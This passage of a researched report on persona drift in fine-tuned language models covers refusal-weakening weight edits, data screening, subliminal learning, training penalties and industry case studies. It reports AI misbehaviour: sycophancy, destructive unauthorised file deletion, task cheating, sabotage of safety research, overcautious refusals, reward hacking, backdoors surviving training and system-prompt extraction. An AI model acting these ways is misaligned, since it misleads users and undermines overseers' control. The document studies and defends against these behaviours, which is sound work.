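Here *a* is the strength, and *a* = 1 removes the direction completely. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens it instead. After this edit, the model needs no steering while it runs.

The team made two kinds of edit to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One weakened the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the other made answers shorter. They then adjusted all the weights through either supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset or reinforcement learning with a separate model scoring the answers. These are averages across the five models:

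| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal behaviour, although only about 0.1% of its examples contained refusals. The shorter answers survived better on average, perhaps because little in the data encouraged longer ones. But the results varied greatly between models, and one returned to its original answer length. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used different data and settings, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning is safer for such edits.

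Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit, even when the behaviour had largely returned. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models learned another way to refuse, though they did not trace it. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore does not show that it still works.

Preventative steering may hold up differently because it changes what a model learns and leaves no fixed edit behind. Glass and colleagues did not test it, and the behaviour that returned in their experiment was a safeguard the models had originally learned. A harmful trait that a model never fully acquired might be harder to bring back, but later training on data that encourages the trait could still teach it. Anyone who fine-tunes a protected model should test it for the trait afterwards, including with prompts that resemble the data from each round of training.

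## Can the choice of data or training objective hold a persona in place?

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting leave the bad examples in the training data and require the developer to know which trait to guard against. A developer could instead find and remove the bad examples, or limit how far training can move the model. Both approaches have worked in experiments, but models pick up some traits from data that looks entirely clean.

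### Scoring answers before training

A trait direction can score training data as well as models. The developer runs each example through the reference model, averages the activations over the answer, and projects the average onto the direction. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the training answer, *a*(*x*, *y*) the average activation and *v* the trait direction, the score is

*v* · *a*(*x*, *y*)

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, call this the vector filter. A high score means that the answer shows the trait, but training on it may change little if the model already answers that way. When Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, they therefore subtracted the score of the model's own answer *y*′ to the same prompt:

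projection difference = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

Suppose a developer is screening training data for sycophancy. One training answer praises a user's poem and scores 5, but the model's own answer praises it almost as much and scores 4.5. Another training answer agrees with a user's mistake about tax law and scores 3, while the model's own answer corrects the mistake and scores 0. The vector filter would rank the poem answer first. Projection difference would rank the tax answer first, with a difference of 3 against 0.5 for the poem. This ranking is better because only the tax answer would teach the model to flatter where it doesn't already.

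The projection difference takes longer to compute than the vector filter because the model has to generate its own answers. For 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. Both scores require only the reference model, so a developer can compute them before fine-tuning.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Data attribution estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. A common tool is the influence function,

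influence of *z* = −∇φ · *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*)

Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, ℓ(*z*) is the loss on example *z*, and the gradient ∇ lists how much each of these changes with each weight. Training on *z* moves the weights to lower ℓ(*z*), and the influence is positive if this movement raises φ. *H* describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights, and its inverse corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. *H* has a row and a column for every trained weight, so researchers either approximate it, often with the EK-FAC method, or leave it out and compare the two gradients directly.

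Kowal and colleagues' method, concept influence, sets φ to the projection onto a trait direction instead of the probability of one particular bad answer. In one test, the model's answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training themes such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while concept influence traced it to themes more closely related to the trait, such as conspiracy theories and criminality.

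The projection difference roughly approximates concept influence. To derive it, Kowal and colleagues leave out *H*, ignore how a weight change from one text affects another, and assume that training moves activations from the model's own answer towards the training answer. These are large simplifications, so the best test is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain.

They did this with Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. Concept influence worked best, but it took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, not counting the time to approximate *H*. The two faster scores were competitive on misaligned opinions and bad medical advice. On math solutions with mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference became less reliable. The model's internal representation of a wrong calculation probably has little in common with that of evil text,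 even if training on wrong calculations makes the model worse. Screening along a trait direction may therefore miss the data whose effects are hardest to foresee.

Screening also helped with ordinary data. OASST1 is a public collection of human-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training a Qwen2 base model on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest also gave 67 on the benchmark, with an evil score of 0.8. The drift from the full set was small, and a random 5% might have reached 67 too. Still, the result suggests that developers can sometimes discard a lot of doubtful data with little loss in performance.

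### Some bad examples matter more than others

In some datasets every example is bad, but some do more damage than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice from Wang and colleagues' data. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each way of choosing which to remove. WildGuard, in the table, is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

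| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Attribution clearly detected something that the harmfulness rating missed, but removing the worst fifth of the data still left the model far from fixed. Training on a random 5% of the data produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of it. If a dataset is bad throughout, removing part of it still leaves enough bad data for the model to learn from.

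The researchers also tried a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. But filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, which suggests that it helps to know how strong each example's effect is as well as whether the example is bad.

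Influence scores depend on the model. Scores from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and the correlations were sometimes negative for career and education advice. Scores from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A dataset screened for one model may therefore still contain the worst examples for another.

It is not clear why some examples do more damage. The most influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but choosing examples by these qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) found a similar pattern among tokens. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, the tokens that training had made much more likely were often expressions of unwarranted certainty and less often medical terms. Leaving such tokens out of the loss cut misalignment by a factor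 of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random tokens had no effect.

Both methods need a model already trained on suspect data, so they are more useful for repeating a run that went wrong than for a first check. They may also help beyond artificial datasets. Paulo and colleagues cite work by Xiao and Aranguri (2026) in which filtering reduced misalignment from production post-training data.

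### Traits that leave no visible sign

Filters that judge an example by its content can fail completely. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) restate the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
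2. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A "student" model trains on the remaining replies without the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open models.

The effect is not limited to numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences were transmitted through eight other fine-tuning tasks. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu trained students on faithful paraphrases by a biased teacher. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when the text contradicted the preference. A trait can even pass through preference data that records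 only which of two answers is better, according to a study cited by Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*

Schrodi and colleagues found a clue to the mechanism. When teachers with different preferences always chose their most probable token, their outputs differed at only a few positions, which the researchers call divergence tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the loss removed most of the effect. But to find them, a developer needs other teachers with different preferences for comparison, which someone who has received a suspicious dataset is unlikely to have.

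Attribution can be done without the other teachers and does not depend on what the text means. Weckbecker and colleagues tested it on three open models with three animals each, with inconsistent results. For Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, training on the top-ranked 30% of examples produced the full effect, while training on only the lowest-ranked examples left the preference below its original rate. For elephants, the same method separated the examples much less well. In OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole examples hardly worked except for dogs. Ranking individual tokens with EK-FAC was more reliable, but usually worse than using divergence tokens.

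The practical importance of subliminal learning is debatable. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the adapter's rank, disappears when training adjusts all the weights, and also varies with the prompt. Qwen originally named wolves 8.9% of the time. After rank-32 training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Switching off the adapter at just the word "Qwen" in that prompt removed most of the effect.

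They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of adapter training. That may be right, but adapters are common in commercial fine-tuning, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service trained the models in which the effect was strongest. The trait is also easier to miss because it depends on the prompt. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both training and testing, the rate for wolves reached 97.9%, but a test with Qwen's usual prompt would have shown almost nothing.

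The most practical safeguard is probably to check where the data came from. A developer can test the model that generated the data for unwanted traits, and preferably choose one from a different family than the model being trained, since most of the evidence that traits pass from teacher to student comes from pairs that share a base model. Using a different family doesn't guarantee protection, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a case in which ordinary language carried a trait between architectures. In the same paper's experiments with chains of models trained on each other's output, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes an automatic method, STIFLE, and reports that it can identify and prevent the transfer without harming task performance.

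### Penalising distance from the reference model

When a developer can't identify the bad data, another option is to limit what training does to the model. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared several ways to do this. The most direct one adds a penalty for departing from the reference model:

*L* = *L*_CE(θ) + λ · *D*_KL(θ, θ₀)

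*L*_CE is the usual loss on the training answers, θ and θ₀ are the current and reference weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. If these are *p*(*t*) and *p*₀(*t*) for token *t*, then

*D*_KL = Σ *p*(*t*) · ln[*p*(*t*) / *p*₀(*t*)]

summed over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the models agree. If the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 10% and "no" 90%, and training moves both to 50%, the divergence is 0.51. If training moves "yes" to 99%, it is 2.22. With an adapter, the penalty takes little extra memory, because switching the adapter off gives back the reference model.

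The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so it can also block learning that the developer wants. Kaczér and colleagues made an algebra task in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the three versions with swapped symbols, the model scored 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and no more than 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. The problem may therefore be limited to tasks that directly contradict what the model has already learned.

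A narrower penalty might avoid this. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a "corridor" that limits movement only along a chosen trait direction during fine-tuning. This should leave the model freer to learn other things, but it again requires knowing the trait in advance. Training might also produce the same trait through other directions, as it did when Grant and colleagues removed only the pull towards evil.

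### Mixing in ordinary conversations

Kaczér and colleagues also tried adding ordinary assistant conversations to the harmful data. They first added random examples from a general instruction dataset, then looked for those that would best counteract misalignment. For this they used models they had deliberately misaligned on other subjects. If ℓ_mis is the average loss of those models on a harmless reply and ℓ_ref is the loss of the aligned model, the score is

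*s* = (ℓ_mis − ℓ_ref) / (ℓ_ref + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps replies with a very low ℓ_ref from dominating the ranking. A high score means that the reply is much more surprising to the misaligned models than to the aligned one, so a model drifting towards misalignment would be pulled back hardest by it. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so the team filtered these out with a list of keywords.

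The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 5,400 examples of harmful medical advice. Both kinds of mixing added 5% more data, or about 270 examples.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 11.2% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.2% | 1.9% | 29.7% |
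| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 4.8% | 52.5% |
| Random conversations | 4.4% | 13.3% | 52.0% |
| Selected conversations | 1.5% | 10.6% | 52.4% |

The selected conversations reduced general misalignment by an average of 94% across the four harmful datasets. Kaczér and colleagues recommend this method overall, partly because the model still learned the narrow task. They treat a high number in the last column as a success because a company that offers fine-tuning wants its customers' training to work. A developer whose data accidentally contained bad medical advice would want a low number there, and might prefer the penalty or steering.

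Mixing also did little harm to other learning. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with or without the added conversations. Accuracy reached 88% with the KL penalty and fell to 38% when the team steered towards evil at the strength used in the other experiments.

In one study, 270 general conversations outweighed 5,400 harmful answers, whereas Wang and colleagues still saw misalignment when 75% of the health advice was correct. The general conversations may help more because they show directly how the assistant should behave outside the harmful subject. Correct medical answers do not constrain the model's behavior on other subjects. The comparison is loose, however, because the two studies used different models and graders.

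A low score after mixing may also be unreliable. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into insecure code, the models looked nearly normal unless the prompt resembled the code data. Kaczér and colleagues tested for some of this risk by asking each general question in three formats, but their models could still misbehave on general questions that sound medical or legal. Most of their results also come from single training runs.

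The KL penalty has a similar weakness. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a model trained with the penalty becomes broadly misaligned after a little more training without it. The penalty seems to keep the harmful behavior narrow without making the model resistant to broader misalignment later.

### When the data are harmless

Most fine-tuning data contains no hidden harm, and it is less obvious that developers need any of these defences for it. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues trained models on mathematics, engineering, legal and cybersecurity data with six objectives:

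- Plain supervised fine-tuning.
- Inoculation prompting, with requests for faults such as bad logic in half of the prompts.
- The KL penalty.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which marks the prompt with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines plain fine-tuning with the pairs of better and worse answers that DPO uses.

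The measure of persona drift was the probability of choosing answers typical of a Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person. On the mathematics data, plain fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting clearly increased this probability, but only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. The KL penalty and ORPO showed no significant drift at any point. Drift was lower overall on the legal data.

Inoculation prompting did no better than plain fine-tuning on these persona measures. This is expected if it works by making bad replies more likely given the prompt, because the replies in this data were correct, and an instruction to reason badly does not make a correct solution more likely. The result suggests that inoculation is useful against a known fault in the data, but not against slow drift from long training on good data.

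The results for ORPO are harder to interpret because its training data, unlike that of plain fine-tuning, included pairs of safe and unsafe answers. This extra safety data may have contributed to the model's stability, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained with DPO had such pairs too and still drifted. The comparison between plain fine-tuning and the KL penalty is easier to interpret, though the model improved less at its task with the penalty, so some of the stability may reflect less learning.

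A model with a more stable persona was not always safer. Averaged over all amounts of training on mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the KL penalty and 8.5% with plain fine-tuning. The paper reports that the penalty slowed the rise in jailbreaks during longer training, but a developer who chose it to stabilize the persona would still need to test for jailbreaks.

For a short run on clean data, plain fine-tuning with before-and-after tests is probably enough. A longer run gives more reason to add a penalty, starting with a light one. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a λ of 0.001, compared with 0.1 in the experiments on harmful data.

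### Repair after training

A developer who finds drift in a finished model can try to train it away, which Wang and colleagues call emergent re-alignment. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on harmless examples. After 200 examples, about 3% of the size of the original dataset, the model no longer gave misaligned answers to their test questions. The harmless data could be unrelated to alignment.

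So the damage is easy to reverse, at least as measured by those questions. This fits the persona account, in which the helpful character is still present and a little evidence is enough to make it dominant again. It also means a developer without a clean checkpoint may not have to start over.

However, a model that answers normally may still retain effects of the earlier training. Re-alignment might suppress the harmful behavior without removing what the model learned, much as fine-tuning restored refusals without undoing the edit in the experiments by Glass and colleagues. Developers should therefore also test a re-aligned model with prompts that resemble the harmful data.

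Starting with a character that resists drift would be better still. Character training builds chosen traits into the assistant but does not by itself ensure that they last. For example, GPT-4o's safety training gave it no clear protection when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on wrong answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest intervening earlier, by curating the pretraining documents from which the bad characters seem to come, but have not yet tested this.

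Some trained behaviours survive later training. Kaczér and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a behaviour tied to a secret trigger persisted through safety training. But a secret trigger rarely appears in later data, so training has little chance to change the behaviour. Training has much more chance to change a persona, because it shows in almost every answer.

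## How can developers use this tracking, and what have they done so far?

Most evidence on persona drift comes from experiments where researchers caused it on purpose, usually in small open models. Large developers have also caused it by accident in chatbots that millions of people use. OpenAI has published reviews of two such cases, and Anthropic has described how it looked for unwanted changes in one of its models during training. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

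### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

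The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 1.2 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the candid reply 1.8 points ahead, but all three together put it 0.6 points behind, and training starts to make flattery more likely. Developers therefore need to test the combined update as well as its parts.

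OpenAI's automated tests of the combined update's behaviour generally looked good, and users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions with real users) seemed to like it. But none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concern against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

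The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up ratings as a metric, and the update had also used those ratings as a reward in training. Such training should improve the ratings whether the replies become more useful or just more flattering.

OpenAI had already published the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. But OpenAI had not turned that section into a test that could stop a launch.

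OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. The review covers only behavioural tests, so it does not show whether a trait direction for sycophancy would have caught the shift.

Outsiders had even less information. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt that weekend to reduce the problem, so any difference might be part of the fix. Someone who can only talk to a chatbot can't easily tell whether its weights or its instructions have changed.

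### A habit that spread from one personality

In the second case, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company did not find this alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT users could choose between several personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins. Per response, it mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did:

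(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher. This explained the goblins in answers given under the Nerdy prompt but not those elsewhere, because training applied that reward only when the prompt was present.

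To find out whether the habit was spreading, the team tracked it throughout training, both with the Nerdy prompt and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so if mentions tripled with the prompt, they roughly tripled without it, though from a much lower level. This is like scoring a trait at successive checkpoints, except that counting a word requires no judge.

OpenAI also describes how the habit can grow from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. If the rewarded answers mention goblins, the examples will too, and the next model will mention them even more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

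The evidence for this explanation is good but circumstantial. OpenAI does not report a direct test, which would train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare them. The Nerdy personality was never available to users in GPT-5.5, yet that model still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. However, its training had started before the team found the cause, so the increase could have come from the reward, the reused answers or both.

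The spread is somewhat surprising given the research on inoculation prompting, since the Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness during training and might have tied the habit to that prompt. It did not, possibly because the prompt never mentioned creatures, so goblins were still unexpected. Tan and colleagues had a similar failure with an instruction that left out the errors in the training code. A developer who trains several personalities into one model should therefore also measure each personality's habits in the others.

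OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for the start of GPT-5.5's training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a worse habit could presumably spread in the same way and might be harder to search for than an unusual word.

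### What Anthropic measured during training

Anthropic has reported more use of internal readings. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company shared only with selected partners, it describes a monitor that ran on transcripts from reinforcement learning. The monitor used sparse autoencoder latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. It worked as follows:

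1. Periodically sample transcripts from training and record the highest activation of each latent.
2. Flag a transcript if that value is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
3. Use Claude to group the flagged transcripts, and discard groups with an innocent explanation, such as a story in which a character lies.
4. Have people review the most worrying groups.

The later steps are needed because a 1% threshold produces many flags. With 50 unrelated latents, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold on at least one latent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

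In one flagged transcript, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a latent for guilt over wrongdoing became active as it planned this. The solution was acceptable in itself, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for something it internally represented as wrong could make it worse in other ways, as in emergent misalignment.

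Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor had found. So internal readings have influenced the training of at least one major model, although they measured concepts in individual transcripts rather than drift in a persona. The company never used the readings as a reward. A measure can stop being informative once training optimises for it, a risk that Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls "Goodharting".

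Anthropic also used persona vectors, but to explain behaviour. Early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions that the user had not authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. Steering towards personas such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made an early version deliberate more and act destructively less often. On the same text, projections onto these vectors were higher in the final model than in the base model, which suggests that post-training had made the model more inclined to deliberate.

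The team took transcripts in which post-trained versions had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had the base and final models continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the base model, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. Because post-trained versions had produced the original misbehaviour, the comparison may exaggerate the increases. Still, a developer who looked only at the rise in caution could have missed these increases.

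Anthropic found it difficult to trace such changes to particular latents, partly because a latent's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands sometimes worked better. OpenAI also found mentions of goblins in its data by searching for words. A developer who has identified a specific bad behaviour should probably try a text search before more elaborate methods.

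Anthropic does not report that persona vector readings changed how it trained Mythos Preview or whether it released the model. It attributes the restricted release largely to the model's ability to find and exploit security holes. In both of OpenAI's cases, user complaints, staff impressions and counts of words led to the decisions.

An internal method did contribute to one earlier decision. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before allowing wide use inside the company. In one test, it used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The reviewers found no coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic gives several reasons why the tests missed them, including that the behaviours were rare and that the tests didn't include very long tasks.

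Some measurements also compared training snapshots. Outside testers gave two unreleased snapshots the beginning of an attempt to sabotage AI safety research and recorded how often each continued it. The earlier snapshot did so in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Whether the later snapshot counts as an improvement therefore depends on which of the other two it is compared with.

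Anthropic has kept comparing later models with their predecessors. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and followed its intended character more closely, but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the company's best results so far on an audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. The audit now includes longer tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, though the company says the audit still has limits.

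### Who chooses the intended character?

To decide which changes are unwanted, developers need a description of what the character should be, which these measurements can't provide. Early descriptions were vague. In late 2021, Anthropic proposed an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", which Understanding AI compares to giving an actor a very thin part. Anthropic's current description, which it calls a constitution, is detailed enough to test a model against.

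For Mythos Preview, Anthropic selected 40 areas where the behavior described in the constitution differs from that of a generically well-behaved model. A second model created about 25 situations per area that forced a choice between the two. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful then scored the roughly 1,000 conversations on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete agreement. Mythos Preview did better than three earlier Claude models on eight dimensions and about as well as the best of them on the other seven.

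The lowest-scoring conversations showed two opposite faults. More often, the model was too cautious, for example refusing to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product. In other cases, it gave in to persistent pressure and began to doubt whether its values were its own. A test that only counted refusals would have scored the excessive caution as a strength. Anthropic acknowledges that a Claude judge may favour answers that resemble its own, and that the conversations were artificial.

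Both companies write the description themselves, and users may want something else. OpenAI's A/B testers seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on that update, OpenAI conceded that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that OpenAI planned to offer several personalities and was exploring ways to give the public a say in the default.

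Offering more personalities would let people choose the character they prefer, but it would also make drift harder to define, because each personality needs its own description and tests. A business that fine-tunes a model has the same problem on a smaller scale. It should at least write down what it wants before training, because afterwards it may be tempted to accept whatever changed.

### Planning a fine-tuning run

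Suppose a housing charity wants a model to draft replies to tenants. It plans to fine-tune an open model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 replies its advisers have sent. Training will take 400 steps, with a checkpoint every 50. The charity's results below are invented.

The charity starts with a short description of the character it wants, borrowing from a published statement where that helps. It then chooses a way to measure each part and decides how much change to accept.

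| Intended character | Measurement | Acceptable change |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Warmth of replies | May rise |
| Tells tenants when they are wrong | Agreement with false beliefs about housing law | Up to 5 points more |
| Admits what it does not know | Invented answers to unanswerable questions | Up to 5 points more |
| Helps with lawful requests and refuses harmful ones | Refusals of both kinds of request | Up to 5 points either way |
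| Has no agenda of its own | Power-seeking, in answers and activations | None beyond the noise |

The second row matters because the charity wants a warm tone, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models agreed more with users' mistakes. The insecure-code experiment is a good reason to check the trait in the last row, even though nobody expects it to change when a model learns about housing law.

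The acceptable change determines the size of the test. If the reference model shows a fault at rate *p*, the number of questions needed to detect a rise of δ is roughly

*n* ≈ 2*p*(1 − *p*) · (2.8 / δ)²

where 2.8 is the number of standard errors that Kaplan used for the smallest detectable drift. With *p* = 10% and δ = 5 points, this is about 560 questions, each asked once of both models.

Next, the charity sets a reference for comparison. It saves the original model, the questions, the system prompt and the exact version of the judge, and tests the original against itself to measure the noise. It should compare later updates with this same reference too. If each update makes the model 2 points more sycophantic, no comparison between consecutive versions will exceed the 5-point limit, but after five updates the model will be 10 points more sycophantic than the original. OpenAI's models also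 came to mention goblins more often gradually, over several versions.

The charity then needs an alarm level for the activation readings. Calibrating the monitor by Nghiem and colleagues would take as much grading as testing every checkpoint of 12 training runs directly. The monitor would reduce the total grading only after another 12 runs, and the charity might have switched to a different base model by then.

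A simpler alarm detects only drift that is unusual for this kind of data. The charity's staff carefully check 2,000 of the replies, and the charity trains three copies of the model on only those, for the same number of steps. Suppose after 150 steps the copies have drifted towards sycophancy by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The charity sets the alarm for that step three standard deviations above the average, at 0.19. It sets a separate level for each checkpoint because harmless drift builds up over time.

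A threshold of two standard deviations would be too low, because if the charity monitors seven unrelated traits, a harmless checkpoint has about a 15% chance of exceeding it on at least one. At three standard deviations, the chance is under 1%. These percentages assume that the charity knows the true standard deviation, but three copies give only a poor estimate of it. The true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Repeating 2,000 replies is also not quite the same as one pass through 10,000. The charity can therefore use the alarm to decide when to run more tests, but it is too rough for deciding whether to release the model.

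### When the alarm goes off

At step 150 of the real run, the drift towards sycophancy is 0.24, which triggers the alarm. The charity pauses training and asks the 560 questions about false beliefs. The reference model agrees with the tenant's mistake 9% of the time and the new checkpoint 19%. This 10-point difference (95% interval about 6 to 14) is well above the limit. The copies trained on checked replies agree 10% of the time, which suggests that something in the unchecked replies caused the increase.

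If the answers had looked normal, the charity should have tested further before dismissing the alarm. It could have tried prompts that resemble the advisers' emails, other system prompts and, if the model has a reasoning mode, running it with that mode on and off. If those answers had also been normal, training could have continued, but the charity should have kept the original alarm level and tested again at the next checkpoint. If the answers get worse without an alarm, the charity should trust the answers over the alarm.

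The quickest remedy is to go back to the checkpoint from step 100, which agrees with false beliefs 12% of the time and is within the limit. If the advisers find its drafts nearly as useful and it passes the other tests, the charity could stop there. This is worth trying because Schreiber and Goldstein's models had learned most of the task by the last safe checkpoint. But a charity that wants to train on new replies every few months would probably have the same problem again, so it makes sense to look for the cause.

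The charity ranks the unchecked replies by projection difference and reads the top 200. Many come from cases in which an adviser first wrote a sympathetic email that accepted the tenant's account, then checked the law and sent a correction the next day. Neither email was a bad reply, but the dataset treats them as separate examples, so the model learns from the first without the correction. The charity can fix the data by joining each pair into one example, which keeps both the friendly tone and the legal advice.

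The charity then retrains from the original model. Continuing from step 150 would take less time, but it might suppress the habit without removing it. If the charity could not repair the data, it could retrain with a defence, such as mild preventative steering against sycophancy or mixing in a small share of ordinary conversations. It would then need to check for side effects, particularly on refusals and on what the model was supposed to learn.

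The final test needs new questions because the charity used the first set to choose its remedy, and the retrained model might do better on those questions than on similar ones. Two advisers should also read a few hundred drafts from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote each. Before they start, the charity should agree on who can stop the release and on what evidence, because OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts in favour of good scores.

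Even a model that passes every test may behave differently with real tenants. Anthropic found the worst problems during monitored use, and OpenAI found sycophancy in its model after launch. The charity could start by giving the model to a few advisers, who would check each draft before sending it and record any replies that seem out of character. It should also keep the previous version ready to run so it can switch back the same day.
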